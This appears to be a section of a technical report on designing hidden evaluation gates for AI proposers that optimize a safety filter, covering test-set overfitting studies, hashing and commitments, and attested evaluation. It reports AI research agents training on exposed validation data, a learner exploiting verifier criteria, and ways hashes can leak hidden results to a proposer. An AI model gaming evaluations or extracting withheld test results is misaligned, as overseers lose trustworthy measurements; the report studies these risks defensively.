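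Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, went further and returned nothing from the hidden tasks. They randomly split each benchmark's tasks into two roughly equal halves. The AI proposer and the AI selector saw scores and traces from one half. The other half was not used to propose changes, choose between them or decide when to stop. Each run had ten rounds, with five proposed candidates per round. Scores on the hidden half still rose by 2.75 to 6.41 points in all six initial settings.

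Instead of gate feedback, the optimizer has a detailed memory of its work. For each accepted edit, the memory records the problem the edit addressed, the visible tasks it was supposed to fix, and what happened. Yu and colleagues didn't test a version with a hidden gate, so the gains show that an optimizer can improve without one, but not how much a gate would have added.

Their results also show the risk of releasing without a gate. When run with Gemini 3.8 Flash, software they had optimized for Claude Opus 5.5 on office tasks scored 68.41 on the hidden tasks, while the unoptimized version scored 73.89. A gate run on Gemini could have stopped that release with a single accept-or-reject reply.

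### Replacing the gate

The team should replace the gate when it has used up its queries or acceptances. It should do so earlier if per-example results leak, if the incoming requests change, or if the current version passes so many gate examples that few failures remain. Splitting the existing 500 requests into two gates of 250 would provide a spare, but the smallest lift each could reliably detect would rise from 4.2 points to 5.9, so labelling new requests every few months is usually better.

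The evaluator should run the original baseline and the current version on the new gate before anyone submits a candidate. Because of selection bias, the current version's lift over the baseline will often be smaller than it was on the old gate. With 500 requests in each gate, the difference between the old and new lifts has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a fall from 3 points to 1 could easily be noise, but a fall from 8 to 1 suggests overfitting.

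The old gate then joins the proposal set permanently, and developers can study the 55 or so requests that the current version still fails.

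## Experiments on overfitting to reused test sets

In the worst case, releasing 20 exact counts could leave the filter's gate score 36 points away from its true pass rate. Nothing like that has shown up on the benchmarks that researchers reuse most. Researchers have tuned image classifiers against the same public test images for years, and the models with better scores have usually done better on new images too. The experiments give a strong reason to withhold the examples, but the case for withholding totals is much weaker unless the gate is small.

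### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are benchmarks for classifying photos into 10 and 1,000 categories respectively. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They took photos from the same sources and gave labellers similar instructions. Then they ran a decade's worth of models on both the old and the new images.

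Every model did worse on the new test images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The newest models generally lost less than the older ones. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images, the newest should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new ones, and each ImageNet point to about 1.1. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

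A uniformly harder test would produce slopes above 1, because a model that is right on 98% of images has fewer borderline cases to lose than one that is right on 86%. Recht and colleagues allow for this by also comparing accuracies on a bell-curve scale, which converts each accuracy into a number of standard deviations. On that scale, the seven CIFAR-10 models in the paper's main table, from weakest to strongest, all lost between 0.42 and 0.47 standard deviations, with no extra loss for the heavily tuned models.

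The new images were probably harder because of how the researchers chose them. Paid workers marked whether each candidate image showed a given ImageNet category. When the researchers kept the images that workers had picked most often (93% of the time on average), accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old set. With images that workers had picked 73% of the time, it was 11.8 points lower. Both new sets had correct labels. A team that collects a second gate could easily introduce a shift like this without noticing.

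Recht and colleagues acknowledge that if test-set reuse had caused the same drop in accuracy for every model, their experiment could not have distinguished that drop from the effect of harder images.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Most Kaggle contests avoid that problem by randomly splitting one pool of test examples into a public part and a private part. The public part works like a gate that returns numerical totals, and the private part works like a report set. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

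They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored on plain accuracy. In 29 of them, the average difference between public and private scores was within about two points, and the differences were spread evenly around zero. Overfitting should be worst among the top 10% of submissions, and the researchers did find some there. In a contest run for the insurer Allstate, which drew 24,532 submissions, the top public scores were about one point too high.

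Roelofs and colleagues ran a stricter test, calculating how often a random split would produce gaps as large as the observed ones. In the four largest accuracy contests, most groups of submissions had more large gaps than chance predicts, and the top submissions had the most. Some mild overfitting therefore probably happened, but it was too small to change the contests' main conclusions. Roelofs and colleagues even question whether limiting test-set reuse makes machine learning more reliable.

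Entrants can still overfit to totals if they try. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting Higgs bosons that drew nearly 2,000 participants. The top team on the public leaderboard, which said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, finished eighth on the private one. Its results had a sharp peak on the public data but not on the private data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of Kaggle's first 15 years, plots other contests with wide gaps between public and private results, but these were chosen for their gaps, so the plots don't show how common such cases are.

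### Why reuse did so little damage

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and the filter team can't count on all of them.

One reason reusing a test set may cause little overfitting is that candidate models resemble each other, so their scores differ less by chance. Mania and colleagues measured this similarity on ImageNet, and Recht and colleagues noticed that the CIFAR-10 networks also shared many errors.

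Having more classes also limits the bias that test-set reuse can create, as shown in a 2019 paper by Feldman, Frostig and Hardt that Bertran and colleagues summarise. ImageNet gets a lot of this protection from its 1,000 categories, while the filter gets very little because it has only two labels.

A third explanation is that people don't behave like attackers. Zrnic and Hardt (2019) modelled "natural analysts", who are swayed by their latest results and stay close to where they started. An AI agent told to raise a score doesn't tire, so it may come closer to the worst case than a human developer.

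Recht and colleagues mention a fourth possibility, which Blum and Hardt had raised with their Ladder method. Researchers as a group may already follow something like the Ladder, because they build on results that clearly beat the previous best and ignore the rest. The data on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet couldn't separate this explanation from the others.

Bertran and colleagues add their own hypothesis that successful strategies have short descriptions. A researcher may see hundreds of scores, but the strategy they keep is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, a learning rate and a batch size. If the strategy fits in a line or two, it can contain very little information about the test set.

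### Research agents that saw only scores

Bertran and colleagues tested this hypothesis in June 2026 with AI research agents built on Claude Opus, an Anthropic language model. Agents suit this test because the experimenter can start a fresh one that has no information from the previous run. Each agent edited a training script, trained a model, submitted it, read the reply and tried again.

The agents worked on eight tasks. Three involved tabular data or sentiment in text, two were image classification on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the others were image generation, language modelling and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The validation sets, which served as gates, had 5,000 to 50,000 examples, or five million tokens of text in the language-modelling task. The agents never had access to the holdout sets, which were the same size. The instructions were neutral and told the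 agents to try a range of approaches.

In the first experiment, the agents received exact numerical scores for up to several hundred rounds. Validation and holdout scores rose together on all eight tasks, with no visible overfitting.

The researchers then replaced the score with their one-bit version of the Ladder, limited to 50 queries and seven improvements. On all eight tasks, the agents performed as well on the holdout as they had with full scores, or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to detect from a yes-or-no answer. On the five classification tasks, the gap between validation and holdout accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points, within the margins that their description-length bound guarantees.

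This is good evidence that a brief reply hinders the proposer little, at least on tasks like these. But the agents given full scores hadn't overfitted either, so this isn't evidence that the brief reply prevented overfitting.

The third experiment tested how short a description of the strategy could be. Whenever an agent set a new best score, the researchers recorded a checkpoint, and a second agent compressed the strategy into at most 32 tokens. A third agent then had to rebuild the model from that message and the training data, without the validation set or the original code. It succeeded at 38 of 41 checkpoints, and the three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. With a blank message, the third agent did only about as well as the first agent's opening attempt, so the short messages did contain useful information. In one language-modelling run with about 30 unusual choices, 16 tokens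 were enough, but performance fell sharply at eight.

A rebuilt model "succeeded" if its score was no more than 5% below the original's in relative terms, so 89.3% accuracy would count as matching 94%. The filter team cares about three-point lifts, and this test could miss one that came entirely from overfitting. The direct comparison of validation and holdout scores is stronger evidence for detecting such a lift.

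Claude may also have seen some of these public datasets in pretraining. For most tasks, the validation and holdout examples came from the same public pool, so memorisation would tend to raise both scores and keep the gap between them small. One task used synthetic gene data that the researchers generated themselves. The agents didn't visibly overfit there either, so memorisation is less likely to explain the whole result.

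### Research agents that could read the examples

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They put the validation examples and labels in the agents' workspace and told the agents that their only goal was to maximize the validation score. For five of the eight tasks they also used smaller validation sets of 200 to 5,000 examples, and for two of those five they included incorrect labels in the data.

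The agents trained on the validation examples in every task. Some fine-tuned the finished model on them, while others mixed them into the training data or switched to them entirely in a second phase of training. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result in relative terms. For example, a model with 80% holdout accuracy would have a validation accuracy above 88%. The two scores usually rose together early in a run, then diverged once the agent began training on the validation data.

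The researchers gave fresh agents descriptions of up to 128 tokens and compared the models the agents rebuilt from them with the originals. The rebuilt models did not retain the gains.

| | Failed to reproduce | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Validation result more than 10% too good | 38 | 0 |
| Gap of 10% or less | 6 | 58 |

A team could use this method to check a winning change it suspects of overfitting. For the filter, someone would describe the change in a few lines, and a fresh agent would rebuild it from that description and the 800 proposal requests. If the improvement depended on particular gate requests, the rebuilt version should lose most of it. But the check would catch only severe overfitting. With the 5% threshold, a candidate that passes 89% of the gate requests would have to fall by more than four points to be flagged. Testing the rebuilt version would also use up a query.

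The half of the study that showed agents examples, rather than only scores, also used aggressive instructions and mostly smaller validation sets, so comparing the two halves doesn't isolate the effect of access. No run combined aggressive instructions with scores alone, which is the case most relevant to a team with an aggressive AI proposer. The smaller sets can't fully explain why agents trained on the validation data, because they also did so in the three tasks where its size stayed the same. Withholding the examples would prevent this training even under aggressive instructions.

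The stress test is also more extreme than most leaks. It gives a program all the examples and labels, so the program can learn the answers, whereas a list of failed requests lets a developer write fixes for those requests. Bertran and colleagues didn't test the intermediate case, in which a proposer reads failures but doesn't train on them. Nakajima's early run is closer to that case, and it gained far more on the questions the loop had studied than on the others.

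### What changes when the gate is small

The smallest validation set in the score-only experiments had 5,000 examples, ten times as many as the filter's gate. On the gate's 500 requests, luck made the best of 20 equally good filters look 2.9 points too good. The same luck would add only 0.9 points on 5,000 examples and 0.3 on 50,000. On sets that large, the agents could have repeatedly chosen candidates that scored well by luck without anyone seeing much of a gap.

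The Kaggle data also suggest that small test sets are riskier. Six of the accuracy contests that Roelofs and colleagues list had public sets of 50 to 400 examples, the size range of many product teams' gates. Three of those six are among the five contests with the largest average gaps. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively recommend at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting.

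The gap in those three contests could also come from the small size of their private sets, which had only 100 to 210 examples. At 80% accuracy, one model's scores on two random sets of 209 examples typically differ by about four points, and an unlucky split shifts the scores of similar submissions in the same direction. The researchers also observed that the gap narrowed among the very best submissions, where adaptive overfitting should have widened it.

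One contest with 35,247 submissions showed almost no sign of overfitting. However, the paper gives the size of the contest's public set as 249,344 in the main text and 696 in the appendix, and these sizes would support very different conclusions about small gates.

A small hidden set is also bad at detecting overfitting. *MS MARCO* (2021), a benchmark for search engines, checked its public leaderboard, which used 5,793 queries, against 45 private queries. Across repeated resamples of the private queries, the public leader ranked third or fourth on average. Overfitting could explain the drop, but so could a little luck on the public set combined with the noise from having only 45 private queries.

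Deliberate attacks work on small test sets when the attacker receives exact scores. Chaibub Neto and colleagues took brain-scan measurements from 628 people, split them into three roughly equal sets, and shuffled the outcomes so that no measurement could predict them. Their simulated attacker submitted one model for each of 300 measurements, then combined the models with the best leaderboard scores. As the attacker combined more models, up to 30, the leaderboard error kept falling while the error on the final set rose.

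### When the search settles on a worse version

An inflated score is embarrassing, but a team can correct it with a report set. The more expensive failure is to release a worse version than one the team already had. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this happens in automatic searches over settings such as the learning rate. They call it overtuning, and express it as a share of the improvement that the search had found:

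$$\text{relative overtuning} = \frac{\text{best true score so far} - \text{final true score}}{\text{best true score so far} - \text{starting true score}}.$$

"Best so far" covers only the versions that the search selected as its leader at some point. Suppose the filter starts at a true pass rate of 86%, and the team accepts a version at 89%, then replaces it with one that looks better on the gate but is really at 88%. The replacement loses one point of the three-point improvement, so the relative overtuning is one third. If the replacement were really at 85%, the relative overtuning would be 4/3. A value above 1 means the team would have done better to keep the original.

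Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven collections of past searches. About 60% of the searches had no overtuning, 70% lost less than a tenth of their improvement, and about 10% ended up worse than they started. These shares exclude the 38.5% of searches in which the true score barely improved at any point. The 10% is therefore about 6% of all searches, and the total is higher if any of the excluded searches also ended worse than they started. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the searches and more than 15% ended worse than they started.

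One collection is especially relevant to small gates because it varied the amount of data. Each search tried 500 random configurations on a two-class task. With 500 labelled examples and a simple split, only 100 were left for validation. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results, and its coefficients give these rough estimates for accuracy:

| Learning algorithm | Validation examples | Winner's score too high by | Winner worse than the best configuration tried by |
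|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic Net (simple) | 100 | 3.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Elastic Net (simple) | 1,000 | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| CatBoost (flexible) | 100 | 5.1 points | 1.8 points |
| CatBoost (flexible) | 1,000 | 2.5 points | 0.7 points |

These gaps are large enough to matter to the filter team, but well below what chance alone could produce. If 500 unrelated filters all had a true pass rate of 86% and were tested on 100 examples, the highest score would be about 10.5 points too high. The observed gaps are probably smaller partly because the configurations are similar to one another.

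The searches in the table ignored their earlier scores, so the inflation came from selection alone. In the same collection, Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two optimizers that use each score to choose the next configuration. Adaptive search was slightly more likely to overtune but lost less when it did, and one optimizer found configurations that were significantly better on test data. In these experiments, using total scores to guide the search helped more than it hurt, even with small validation sets.

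Schneider and colleagues summarise a 2025 comparison by Schröder and co-authors on 64 datasets. Larger validation sets reduced the score inflation from picking the top scorer, but inflation from the optimizer adapting to its scores could persist.

Schneider and colleagues also found that, in two of the collections, overtuning was more common on two-class tasks than on tasks with many classes. This fits the theory about the number of possible answers, but the two kinds of task also used different metrics.

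Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lévesque, covering 118 datasets, in which setting aside an extra set just to choose the winner made the final models worse because it left less data for the search. Repeating cross-validation five times worked better. In the fitted model, it removed 2.8 points of inflation compared with a simple split, but it required 25 training runs per configuration. An automated proposer that can start afresh each time could use repeated cross-validation on its own examples before it uses a gate query.

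### Prompt and agent optimizers

There is less evidence about tools that rewrite prompts or agent software, and the graphs in such papers can mislead. *SPLICE* stores each prompt's validation score and always keeps the highest, so the best score can't fall, even if every new prompt is useless. A rising line of best gate scores therefore doesn't show progress, and *SPLICE* reports test scores instead.

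An evaluator could rerun the surviving prompts on fresh examples every round instead of reusing their stored scores, but that uses up data quickly. With the settings in *SPLICE*'s illustration, 145 fresh examples per round are enough for 95% confidence that the best prompt's true score hasn't fallen by more than 20 points in that round. By the same worst-case formula, a limit of 3 points would require about 6,400 examples per round.

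Gao and colleagues' comparison, with 200 validation examples, is the most useful one at a realistic size. Their simple gate accepted many useless changes, yet its finished systems did nearly as well on separate test examples as those from the much stricter TRUST gate. Most of the useless changes must have been nearly harmless, at least by the benchmark's measure. Zhao and colleagues' gates of 20 tasks were less reliable, and BetterHarness's worst run left the retail agent well below its starting point. For a team with a gate that small, a bad release is a greater risk than an inflated score, and hiding the totals would not prevent a bad release.

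## What hashes prove and what they can give away

When the evaluator returns only totals, the filter team has to trust that 445 requests passed and that the baseline ran on the same 500 requests. Hashes let an auditor check some of this later without showing the proposer any gate examples. But a poorly chosen hash can reveal the per-example results the evaluator is withholding.

### How a hash works

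SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing even one label in the file changes the hash completely, and nobody has yet found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Nobody knows a way to work backwards from the hash to the file either, so an attacker has to guess the file's contents, hash the guess and compare the two hashes.

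A hash depends on the exact bytes, so harmless reformatting changes it too. If one program writes a threshold as 2.0 and another writes 2.00, the hashes won't match. O'Hare avoids this by converting each model, before hashing it, to a standard form in which equal numbers are always written the same way.

### What to hash

| File | What an auditor can check with its hash |
|---|---|
| Candidate | The team released the same version that the evaluator tested |
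| Gate manifest | All candidates ran on the same examples |
| Grader and its settings | Nobody changed the scoring between the baseline and the candidate |
| Decision rule | Nobody changed the threshold after seeing the counts |
| Private result file | The per-example results are the ones recorded at the time, and they add up to the published totals |

The manifest already covers the grader and settings, but separate hashes show which part changed. For the filter's accepted candidate, the evaluator's record could look like this, with shortened, made-up hashes:

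```
Query:                   7 of 20
Candidate filter-c07:    4be07a...
Baseline filter-v12:     c1930d...
Gate manifest (salted):  9f2c41...
Grader and settings:     70ad5e...
Decision rule:           e2586b...
Result file (salted):    18f3c7...
Passed:                  445 of 500 (baseline 430)
Decision:                ACCEPT
Previous record:         a94d02...
Signature:               evaluator
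```

"Salted" means the evaluator added a secret random value before hashing. The evaluator must keep the files and salts, because an auditor needs both to check the hashes.

A team that uses a model through a provider's service can hash its own prompts and code but not the model, so it has to rely on the model name that the provider returns. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026), which tests whether AI models can trace failures in agent logs, excluded one model because the returned name varied between requests.

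Anyone who can edit both a file and its recorded hash can change the file and update the hash to match. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which proposes a common format for agent tests, acknowledges that anyone who handles its current unsigned reports could edit them. One solution is a keyed hash such as HMAC, which only someone with the secret key can compute. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs an agent's tools holds the key, so the language model can't forge a receipt for a tool call that never happened. But anyone who can check a keyed hash can also create one. A digital signature suits an outside auditor better, because the evaluator signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

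### Committing to a set before the test

With a commitment, the evaluator can fix the report set in advance without revealing it:

1. The evaluator puts the 700 requests and their labels in a file and generates a random 32-byte salt.
2. It publishes the SHA-256 hash of the salt followed by the file.
3. It runs the test, and the team publishes the result.
4. It releases the salt and the file, and anyone can recompute the hash.

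The evaluator can't replace the file after step 2, because it couldn't find another file with the same hash. The salt keeps outsiders from testing guesses about the contents. Even a 16-byte salt has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and trying them all at ten billion per second would take about 10^21 years. For the gate set, step 4 has to wait until the team retires the gate, though an auditor can see the file earlier in confidence.

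Salts matter most when the hidden value has few possibilities, because without a salt anyone could hash every possibility and find the match. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, built a small demonstration in which an AI judge publishes a salted hash of its score before learning which model wrote the answer. The judge then reveals the score and the salt so that the hash can be checked.

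A hash doesn't show when someone made a file. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) lists hashes and creation times for its 16 planning documents, but the times come from the researchers' own computer, and the paper offers them "as a record, not as proof". A timestamping service can provide outside evidence that a file existed by a given time by signing its hash together with the current time. OpenTimestamps provides such evidence by anchoring hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. Both methods require only the hash, so the file can stay private.

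*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (Panossian, 2026) sealed its analysis plan with both kinds of timestamp, then assigned treatments using random bits that a public source published only after the plan was sealed. An evaluator could similarly commit to all 1,200 hidden requests and then use a future public random number to divide them between the gate and report sets. An auditor would then notice if anyone redrew the split.

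### Opening one example to an auditor

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check a few labels without receiving the whole gate. The evaluator hashes each example with its own salt, then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one root hash remains. The evaluator publishes only the root.

To open one of the 500 examples, the evaluator gives the auditor its text, label and salt, plus nine other hashes. The auditor uses these to recompute the root. If the result matches the committed root, the example was in the committed set. Each example needs its own salt because one of the nine hashes is that of a neighbouring example, and without a salt the auditor could try to guess that example and check the guess against its hash.

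A simpler method works for a set this small. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, hashed each line of two sealed lists of predictions with its own salt, then hashed the file of those hashes. For 500 examples, that file would be 16,000 bytes. A tree saves much more space with millions of records.

The auditor should choose the examples at random after the evaluator has published the root. If 5% of the labels are wrong, opening 60 examples gives the auditor about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Any example the auditor shows the proposer then belongs in the proposal set.

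### How hashes leak gate results

The most direct attack is to guess the examples. Suppose the evaluator publishes an unsalted hash of each gate request, and the proposer can read the company's traffic logs. If the 500 gate requests were drawn from a log of ten million, a laptop could hash the entire log in seconds and find them all. Including the label in each hash only doubles the number of guesses, and a match then reveals the label too.

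*ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) addresses this problem in records of simulated negotiations between AI buyers and sellers. The records include the most each buyer would pay, and few prices are plausible. The paper therefore uses HMAC with a new secret 32-byte key for each hidden record, and stores the key with an encrypted copy of the record.

Secret salts don't help if the evaluator publishes a fixed hash for each example beside its result. The hash is then a pseudonym, no safer than a label like "example 17", so the evaluator has in effect returned the list of failures.

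A single hash can also reveal which examples failed. Suppose a later candidate fails only five of the 500, and the evaluator publishes an unsalted hash of the failed identifiers. If the proposer knows the identifiers and their format, the number of possible lists is

$$\binom{500}{5} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{11}.$$

Fast graphics hardware can make ten billion guesses per second, enough to check them all in about 26 seconds. Smaller groups are even easier to search. If two of the 75 harmful requests got through, there are only 2,775 possible pairs. With 55 failures among 500, there are far too many possible lists to search, but it would be unwise to rely on frequent failures to keep a candidate's results secret.

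Even when guessing is impossible, an unsalted result hash shows whether two candidates had exactly the same results. Suppose the proposer adds a rule about passwords, and the total stays at 445. If the result file contains only identifiers and outcomes, a matching hash means the rule changed no outcomes, while a different hash means it fixed as many requests as it broke. The total alone would not show which had happened.

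The evaluator should therefore use a new salt for every result file. The hash then looks random to the proposer and adds no useful information to the 9 bits that an exact count can carry. The gate manifest needs one secret salt for as long as the gate is in use, because its hash has to stay the same to show that the gate hasn't changed. File names can leak information too, so a name like "portuguese-password-requests.json" shouldn't appear in a public record.

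### Integrity without independence

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not that the developers worked without knowledge of its contents. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Lee (2026) describes an example from a 400-task test of agents that answer business questions from databases. Before the final test, Lee found five phrases in the agent's hand-written vocabulary that matched 16 of the 80 test tasks but no development or validation questions. The phrases could only have come from the test set. Lee deleted them, and the hashes registered earlier were still valid. Lee acknowledges that deleting the phrases couldn't undo other choices that knowledge of the test might have influenced.

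Meiklejohn had a similar problem in a project to recognise songs in concert recordings (*The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, 2026). One integrity check compared a value in a manifest with one recomputed from stored data, and the two matched because both came from the same contaminated calculation.

Hashes also can't find paraphrases. "How do I kill a frozen process?" and "How can I kill a process that has frozen?" have unrelated hashes. Similarly, two copies of one performance in Meiklejohn's recordings could have different hashes. *Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for engineers, warns that text-overlap checks can miss paraphrases too.

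A hash also does not show that the labels are correct. Lee relabelled 50 tasks after a delay, without seeing the original labels, and agreed with 46 of them. If any of the four disputed labels are wrong, the file's hash will still match as long as the file has not changed.

Zhu and Pu used versioned manifests and content hashes to freeze their definitions, output-reading programs and metrics. They also generated a separate set of 216 agent logs and froze it before running the models. The main pattern held on this new set, but the same generator had produced both sets. The result is good evidence that the pattern wasn't an accident of the first sample, but, as Zhu and Pu recognise, it provides little evidence about other kinds of failure.

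### Evidence that the test took place

An evaluator could invent 500 results, hash the file and sign the record, and every hash would match. Attested evaluation addresses this by running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that the machine's operator can't read or alter. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) load the encrypted model, test program and dataset into this environment, which releases a single overall result after the test. The hardware signs the result together with hashes of the model, program and dataset, and the signed statement goes into a public log. This suits a counts-only gate well because outsiders can check that the test ran without seeing any examples.

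Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens per second and $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same model, uncompressed, ran on a graphics processor at 202 tokens per second and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, so the protected version was about 48 times as expensive. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its price for ordinary processors without the protection. If the filter used this model and 200 tokens per request, one pass over the gate would take about 15 hours and cost $6, compared with eight minutes and 12 cents on the unprotected graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect the cost to fall to about five times the normal price on graphics processors with built-in protection, though users would still have to trust the hardware maker.

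*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) reports a small test in which its system rejected two kinds of cheating, an old signed statement presented as new and a forged result attached to a genuine statement. The test used a stand-in for the model's hash, so it demonstrates the signing step but not a full evaluation.

Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove that a calculation was correct without trusted hardware and without revealing the model or the inputs. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports proof times of about 50 and 275 seconds for two systems at 15 million parameters. At 50 seconds per request, the filter's gate would take about seven hours. That might be acceptable for a small filter, but *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the method as still too computationally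 demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters.

### Missing runs and unused commitments

Even a genuine result can mislead if the evaluator hides others. Suppose the evaluator commits to ten report sets of 700 requests each, tests the final filter on all of them and reveals only the best result. The filter would look about two points better than it is, and the revealed commitment would still pass verification. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a proposal for sealed AI exams, argues that secret questions and a standard testing program don't prevent such selective reporting unless entrants must also freeze and commit to their submissions.

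The evaluator should therefore keep a public, numbered list of every commitment, including those it never uses. Gracia leaves the timestamps of withdrawn lists in place and declares each withdrawal in a later manifest. But those manifests are private, so readers can't check that Gracia declared every withdrawal.

Runs can go missing in the same way. Including the previous record's hash in each new one exposes a record removed from the middle, but not one removed from the end. Zhu and Chang tested this by committing to 30 planned negotiations before running them, then withholding the last record. The other 29 still formed a valid chain. Only the advance list revealed the gap, and the checking program marked the coverage as inconclusive. Their whole system added only about 0.02% to the model's running time. For the filter's gate, issuing a numbered ticket before each of the 20 queries would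 also reveal a missing record.

Zhu and Chang concede that their system can't detect a run that never received a ticket, and in their prototype one operator held all the keys. In *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, independent witnesses sign snapshots of the log so that the operator can't show different histories to two auditors. The signatures still don't reveal a run that the operator never logged. A team that needs to rule out secret trial runs has to give the hidden examples to someone with no stake in the result.

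## Diagnosing a rejected candidate without opening the gate examples

A proposer that receives "rejected, 421 of 500" can work out that its candidate passed nine fewer gate requests than the baseline, but not which kinds of request failed. This is the main objection to returning only counts. Engineers usually fix a fault by looking at the failures, and several experiments suggest that AI proposers also do better when they can see them.

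### How much detail helps

In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) had an AI proposer rewrite harnesses, the code that builds a language model's prompts and handles its answers. They varied what the proposer could read about earlier attempts in one test, on a text-classification task with 50 readable examples. The best accuracy was 41.0% with scores only, 34.9% with scores and written summaries, and 57.0% with full traces. Mukherjee and Tanjim suggest the summaries hid which model call had caused a failure.

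These figures need caution. A single run on 50 examples can't produce 41.0%, because each example is worth two percentage points, and the finished harness averaged 73.0% on the same task elsewhere in the paper. The figures also closely match those from an earlier experiment in *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), so they may not be independent evidence. *Meta-Harness* reported a best accuracy of 41.3% with scores only, 38.7% with summaries and 56.7% with traces. The median candidates scored 34.6%, 34.9% and 50.0% respectively. The finished harness from the full-trace version averaged 48.6% on separate test examples, compared with 40.9% for the best existing harness.

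Mukherjee and Tanjim's broader comparison found almost no benefit from letting the proposer read traces. Across 17 tasks, average accuracy was 64.1% with traces and 63.9% with only a single score. Traces gave better results on ten tasks and worse results on seven. The average on three safety tasks rose from 0.754 to 0.781, but only one of the three improved noticeably.

A proposer can also learn from a record of its own changes. *EMHO* (2026) tested this with a navigation agent, which succeeded on 76.7% of tasks when its optimizer had both traces and a history of earlier revisions. Success fell to 70.0% without traces, 66.7% without the history and 63.3% with neither. Judging by the percentages, the set probably had about 30 tasks, so the largest gap may be only four tasks. But a history reveals nothing more about the gate examples if it contains only the proposer's edits and the replies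 it has already received.

Ray and Goyal (2026) found the largest effect, in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*. They gave two language models the same 50 short text-adventure games. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, a system called VeriHarness checked it, and the model had at most four attempts per game. With an ordinary error message, the models won 14 and 8 games. When the feedback also included the rejected command and up to 12 commands that the game would have allowed, they won 36 and 29, gains of 44 and 42 percentage points. Feedback without the allowed commands produced only 18 and 9 wins, so most of the gain came from including them.

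That experiment doesn't test a counts-only gate. The ordinary error message already identified the failed command, and the models used the feedback to retry the same game, so the results don't show whether they would improve on others. For the filter, the equivalent of the allowed commands is the correct label for each failed request, which the gate is meant to hide.

More detail about the scoring can also mislead a proposer. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of an AI learner that improved robot-control programs. Both could study practice runs, but only one could read the benchmark's success criteria. Some criteria included requirements that were missing from the instructions, such as pressing a blue button exactly twice between two groups of red presses.

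On 16 tasks whose criteria didn't match the instructions, the learner that read the criteria reached 51.6% success, against 27.8% for the other. The researchers then rewrote the criteria to match the instructions and rescored the same runs. The lead disappeared: the learner that had read the original criteria scored 45.0%, and the other scored 47.2%. If the filter's graders apply a rule that is missing from its written policy, the evaluator should add the rule to the policy so that the proposer doesn't have to infer it from gate failures.

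### Finding the same fault in the proposal set

The proposal set can supply most of this detail. Lee and colleagues' proposer read failures from a search set and never saw test results, and Huang and colleagues tested their programs on layouts that the learner hadn't used. These results support giving a proposer readable failures, but don't show that the failures must come from the gate.

A similar failure may be less useful than the one that caused the rejection. Rong He tested this in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), using small language models that revised their own instructions. The editing model read either a failed target question or another failure from the same category. With Qwen3-4B, revisions fixed the target question 20.0 percentage points more often when the model had read that question. With Phi-4-mini, the advantage was 6.7 points, which could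 be due to chance.

The advantage of reading the target failure disappeared for an agent that answered questions by writing code to search a shop database. Reading that failure produced 0.8 points fewer repairs than reading another failure from the same family. Failures in a family often had the same cause, such as a helper program that read only the first page of a customer's orders. Reading a failure from a different family was much less useful.

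Fixing the target question also often failed to improve results elsewhere. When Qwen's instructions contained no planted error, its revisions lowered accuracy on separate questions by 0.2 to 1.0 points on average, whichever kind of failure it had read. When the instructions contained a bad rounding rule that caused many failures, accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.4 points. The models were small and the faults mostly artificial, but the results suggest why the substitution can work. If many requests fail for the same reason, the proposer can find that reason in the proposal set. A failure peculiar to one gate request may be fixable only by reading that request, but the fix will probably do little for new requests.

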